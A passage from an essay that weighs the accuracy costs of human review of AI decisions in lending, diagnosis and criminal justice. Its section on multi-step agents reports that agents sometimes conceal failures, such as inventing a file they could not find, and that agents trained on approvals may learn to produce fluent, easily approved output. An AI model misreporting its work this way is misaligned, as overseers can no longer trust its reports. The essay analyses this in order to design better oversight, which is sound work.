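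That result may not carry over to the bank. A doctor can add the model's suggestions to her own, but an officer who wants to approve a loan that the system would refuse has to either follow the system or overrule it. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly found that combining people with AI made results worse when people chose from fixed options. It seemed to improve results when people created something, such as a text or an image, but that improvement was not statistically significant.

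Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the experiments understate how well people can do. Only 10 of the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues covered included conditions in which participants learned whether their answers were right. When participants got both this feedback and explanations of the AI's output, they and the AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone by about 0.3 standard deviations. They fell short by about the same amount when they got explanations without feedback.

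None of those experiments directly compared people with and without feedback, so something else about the studies may explain the difference. The estimate of 0.3 is also too uncertain to rule out no benefit. In three studies for which Berger and colleagues had detailed data, participants learned mainly to side with a better AI system when they had useful signals. That is worth learning, but an officer who learned it well would seldom override the system.

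### A doctor who is worse than the system she checks

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of an AI system that works through simulated cases by asking for information and ordering tests. Microsoft AI announced it in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and physicians 47%.

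The physicians worked alone, without the specialist colleagues they might consult in a hospital. More importantly for oversight, the study compared doctors with the system but did not test how well doctors check the system's work. Checking a diagnosis is a different skill from making one. A doctor who would never have thought of a rare disease may still notice that a blood test rules it out.

If a system is wrong in 17% of cases, a doctor's review reduces errors only if she rejects wrong diagnoses at more than about five times the rate at which she rejects correct ones. The endoscopists who judged bowel lesions with AI achieved a ratio of nearly eight, so a doctor who scored low in Microsoft's study could still be a useful checker. But if the system is wrong in only 2% of cases, the ratio would have to be more than 49.

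Microsoft plans a hospital study in which patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with doctors' independent ones. This should show whether the system remains accurate with real patients, but testing oversight would also require doctors who could overrule the system.

### When the system takes many steps

A scoring system produces one number for the officer to check. An AI agent carries out a task in many steps and chooses most of them itself. A lending agent might request an applicant's bank statements, read his payslips, write to his employer, calculate his income and draft the decision. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents complete steps faster than people can meaningfully review them.

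Suppose the agent takes 40 steps for each of 1,000 applications a week. If the officer had to approve every step in a 40-hour week, she would have 3.6 seconds for each. She would probably stop reading them, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue". Checking only the final decision would not be enough either. If the agent got each step right 99.5% of the time and its errors were independent, about 18% of applications would contain at least one wrong step. Many of these errors would be harmless, but a misread payslip at the third step could make every later calculation wrong while the final letter still looked reasonable.

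An officer might rely on the agent's own summary instead. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced software developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. They also cite evidence that agents sometimes conceal failures in their reports, for example by inventing a file they could not find. If that happened here, the officer could read a summary of a bank statement that the agent had never opened.

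Poor oversight may also make later systems harder to oversee. If a developer trains agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, the agents may learn to produce that kind of output. Mitchell and colleagues offer this partly as a reply to people who expect better-trained AI to make oversight unnecessary. They describe a possible mechanism but do not measure how often it occurs.

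They propose using human attention more selectively. A bank could let the agent collect documents freely but require approval before it contacted an employer or refused a loan. Software could check the arithmetic, and the agent could present related steps together, so that the officer saw the payslip beside the income figure. This would make her job possible, but someone would have to decide in advance which steps mattered, and would probably not include reading a payslip.

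### What an average leaves out

A system can be more accurate than people on average and still be worse for some applicants. Suppose 50 of the bank's 1,000 applicants are seasonal workers, and 10 of the system's 20 errors involve them. Its error rate is then 20% for seasonal workers and about 1% for everyone else.

The officer would do harm by reviewing everybody, but she could do some good by reviewing only the seasonal workers. She would correct five errors and add two, so the total would fall from 20 to 17. The bank can therefore check only some decisions, provided its analyst has found out where the system is weak.

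Averages also count all errors equally. Wu and colleagues had specialists rate the potential harm of each piece of medical advice, and found that following a model's advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. More than 80% of these severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test. Reviewers can easily miss an omission because everything on the screen may be correct. But doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so a patient who would otherwise wait months for a specialist might reasonably take the AI's advice.

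A system's accuracy can also fall when conditions change. All the models that Wu and colleagues tested did worse when doctors changed case details that should not have affected the advice. At the bank, a system trained on years of low unemployment might misjudge everyone in a town whose main factory had just closed, and the bank could not detect this from the system's past accuracy.

People can respond to such problems without reviewing each output. Gaube and colleagues count stopping, retraining and redesigning a system as intervention, and note that overseers can work from weeks of combined data. The bank's analyst could see missed payments rising in the town and suspend automatic approvals there. She would respond more slowly than a perfect reviewer of individual loans, but she would not add 49 mistakes a week before a problem appeared.

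Another AI system could do some of this checking, so a second look does not necessarily require a person. Wu and colleagues found that having models review one another's advice could reduce errors, especially when the models came from different companies and a strong one made the final revision.

People are harder to replace in deciding what the system is for. Even very accurate predictions of who will repay don't determine how much risk the bank should accept to lend to more first-time buyers, or whether it should hold payments missed during a parent's illness against an applicant. Managers have to make and defend these decisions, though they can do so once for thousands of applications.

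### Who bears the extra errors?

All this supports some human oversight, but not a rule that a person must review every decision. A defender of that rule could argue that human review matters apart from its results, and accept 59 errors instead of 20 so that a responsible person considers each applicant.

The officer makes 49 new errors and corrects 10, which leaves 39 extra errors. These fall unevenly on the people who benefit from having a human decision. If the system correctly approves about four applicants for every one it correctly refuses, and the officer overrides both kinds of decision equally often, about four in five of her new errors will be refusals of people who should have had a loan. The rest will be loans to people who probably cannot repay them, which hurt both the bank and the borrowers.

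Responsibility is a poor justification for these errors, because it means accepting extra mistakes so that somebody can take responsibility for them. A wrongly refused applicant does benefit from having someone who can explain the refusal and answer for it, but most of these applicants would have got their loans if the officer had not intervened.

The bank can also provide much of this responsibility with fewer errors by having the officer review refusals only when applicants ask. Suppose 20 refused applicants ask for a review, and the system has wrongly refused four of them. At her usual rates, the officer would correct two of those errors and wrongly approve about one of the other 16 applicants, so the total would fall from four errors to about three. Anyone who wanted a human explanation could have one, and managers would still answer for the system as a whole.

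The argument from dignity is harder to satisfy in this way, because on that view each person is owed a human decision from the start. On the same view, human decisions also benefit all 1,000 applicants, including the 941 whose decisions are still correct. But they raise each applicant's risk of a wrong decision from 2% to 5.9%. Some people might accept that in return for a person's full attention, but an officer with 2.4 minutes for each file cannot give them that.

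An organisation could lose less accuracy by having the person decide first and the AI system review her decision. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered first and then got the system's opinion scored 82%, compared with 75% before they saw it. The system alone scored 87% or 90%. Unaided doctors therefore scored 12 to 15 points below the system, while doctors who had its second opinion scored 5 to 8 points below, and that smaller gap might be due to chance. The doctor still makes a real decision under this arrangement, though it takes at least as much of her time as working without AI.

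### A loan, a diagnosis and a prison sentence

Whether human oversight is worth the remaining loss of accuracy depends on the decision. For a loan, the case for accepting that loss is weak. The bank mainly wants to predict repayment, and a more accurate prediction serves most applicants better than a human one. Someone wrongly refused can lose a house, but a quick review on request could often prevent that.

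A wrong diagnosis can kill, so an extra 39 wrong diagnoses per 1,000 would be much worse than the same number of errors at the bank. Patients also have strong reasons to want a human doctor. They may need someone to break bad news and to help them decide whether a few more months of life are worth the side effects of treatment. But a doctor can do these things after an AI system has identified the disease. If the system is more accurate, respect for the patient seems to require giving him the better diagnosis and then talking to him about it. A doctor who overruled the system to preserve her own role would be putting her dignity before the patient's health.

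The comparison works less well for a prison sentence, because there is often no independent fact to check it against. A court can later find out whether a defendant reoffended, but not whether he deserved four years or five. An AI system might match the sentences that experienced judges give, but this would make it accurate only if those judges were right. The figures of 20 and 59 errors therefore have no clear meaning here, and no one can show that requiring a human judge would lead to 39 more mistakes. This leaves more room for arguments from equal standing and dignity, which are also strongest when the state takes away someone's liberty.

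Guilt is different because the defendant either committed the crime or did not. If human juries made 39 more wrong verdicts per 1,000 than an AI system, some innocent people would go to prison whom the AI system would have acquitted. A defender of juries could reply that only citizens who live under the same law have the authority to convict. That is a serious argument, but she has to be able to make it to an innocent prisoner. She should also be able to say whether any number of wrongful convictions would change her mind.

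### Letting people choose a human

The person affected could decide whether a human decision is worth the extra risk of error. The bank might offer every applicant a choice between the system and an officer, and publish how often each is wrong. Those who cared most about being heard by a person would accept the risk for themselves, without imposing it on applicants who just wanted the right answer. The choice would also protect people who preferred the system because they expected a human to be prejudiced against them.

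Letting applicants choose the officer might reduce accuracy very little. If 100 typical applicants chose her, she would correct one error and add about five. But people with unusual circumstances would have more reason to choose her. If 100 of them did, and their files contained 10 of the system's 20 errors, she would correct five and add four or five, leaving the total about the same. She would also have 24 minutes for each applicant instead of 2.4, so she should be more accurate than estimated here.

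The choice would be real only if the officer were fast and affordable enough that people other than the desperate or the rich would choose her. Applicants would also have to understand what they were choosing. In experiments by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, people seemed to prefer human judges largely because they expected them to be more accurate. Someone who chooses the officer for that reason is mistaken about which option is more accurate, so he has not agreed to accept more errors for the sake of dignity. The bank should correct this mistake before he decides.

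Letting people choose also works badly when others bear the consequences. A patient who insists on a human diagnosis mostly risks his own health, unless he has an infectious disease. A defendant's choice of judge affects victims and the public, who have an interest in a correct verdict. An innocent defendant has good reason to choose the more accurate judge, but a guilty one would be better off with whichever judge is more likely to acquit him by mistake.
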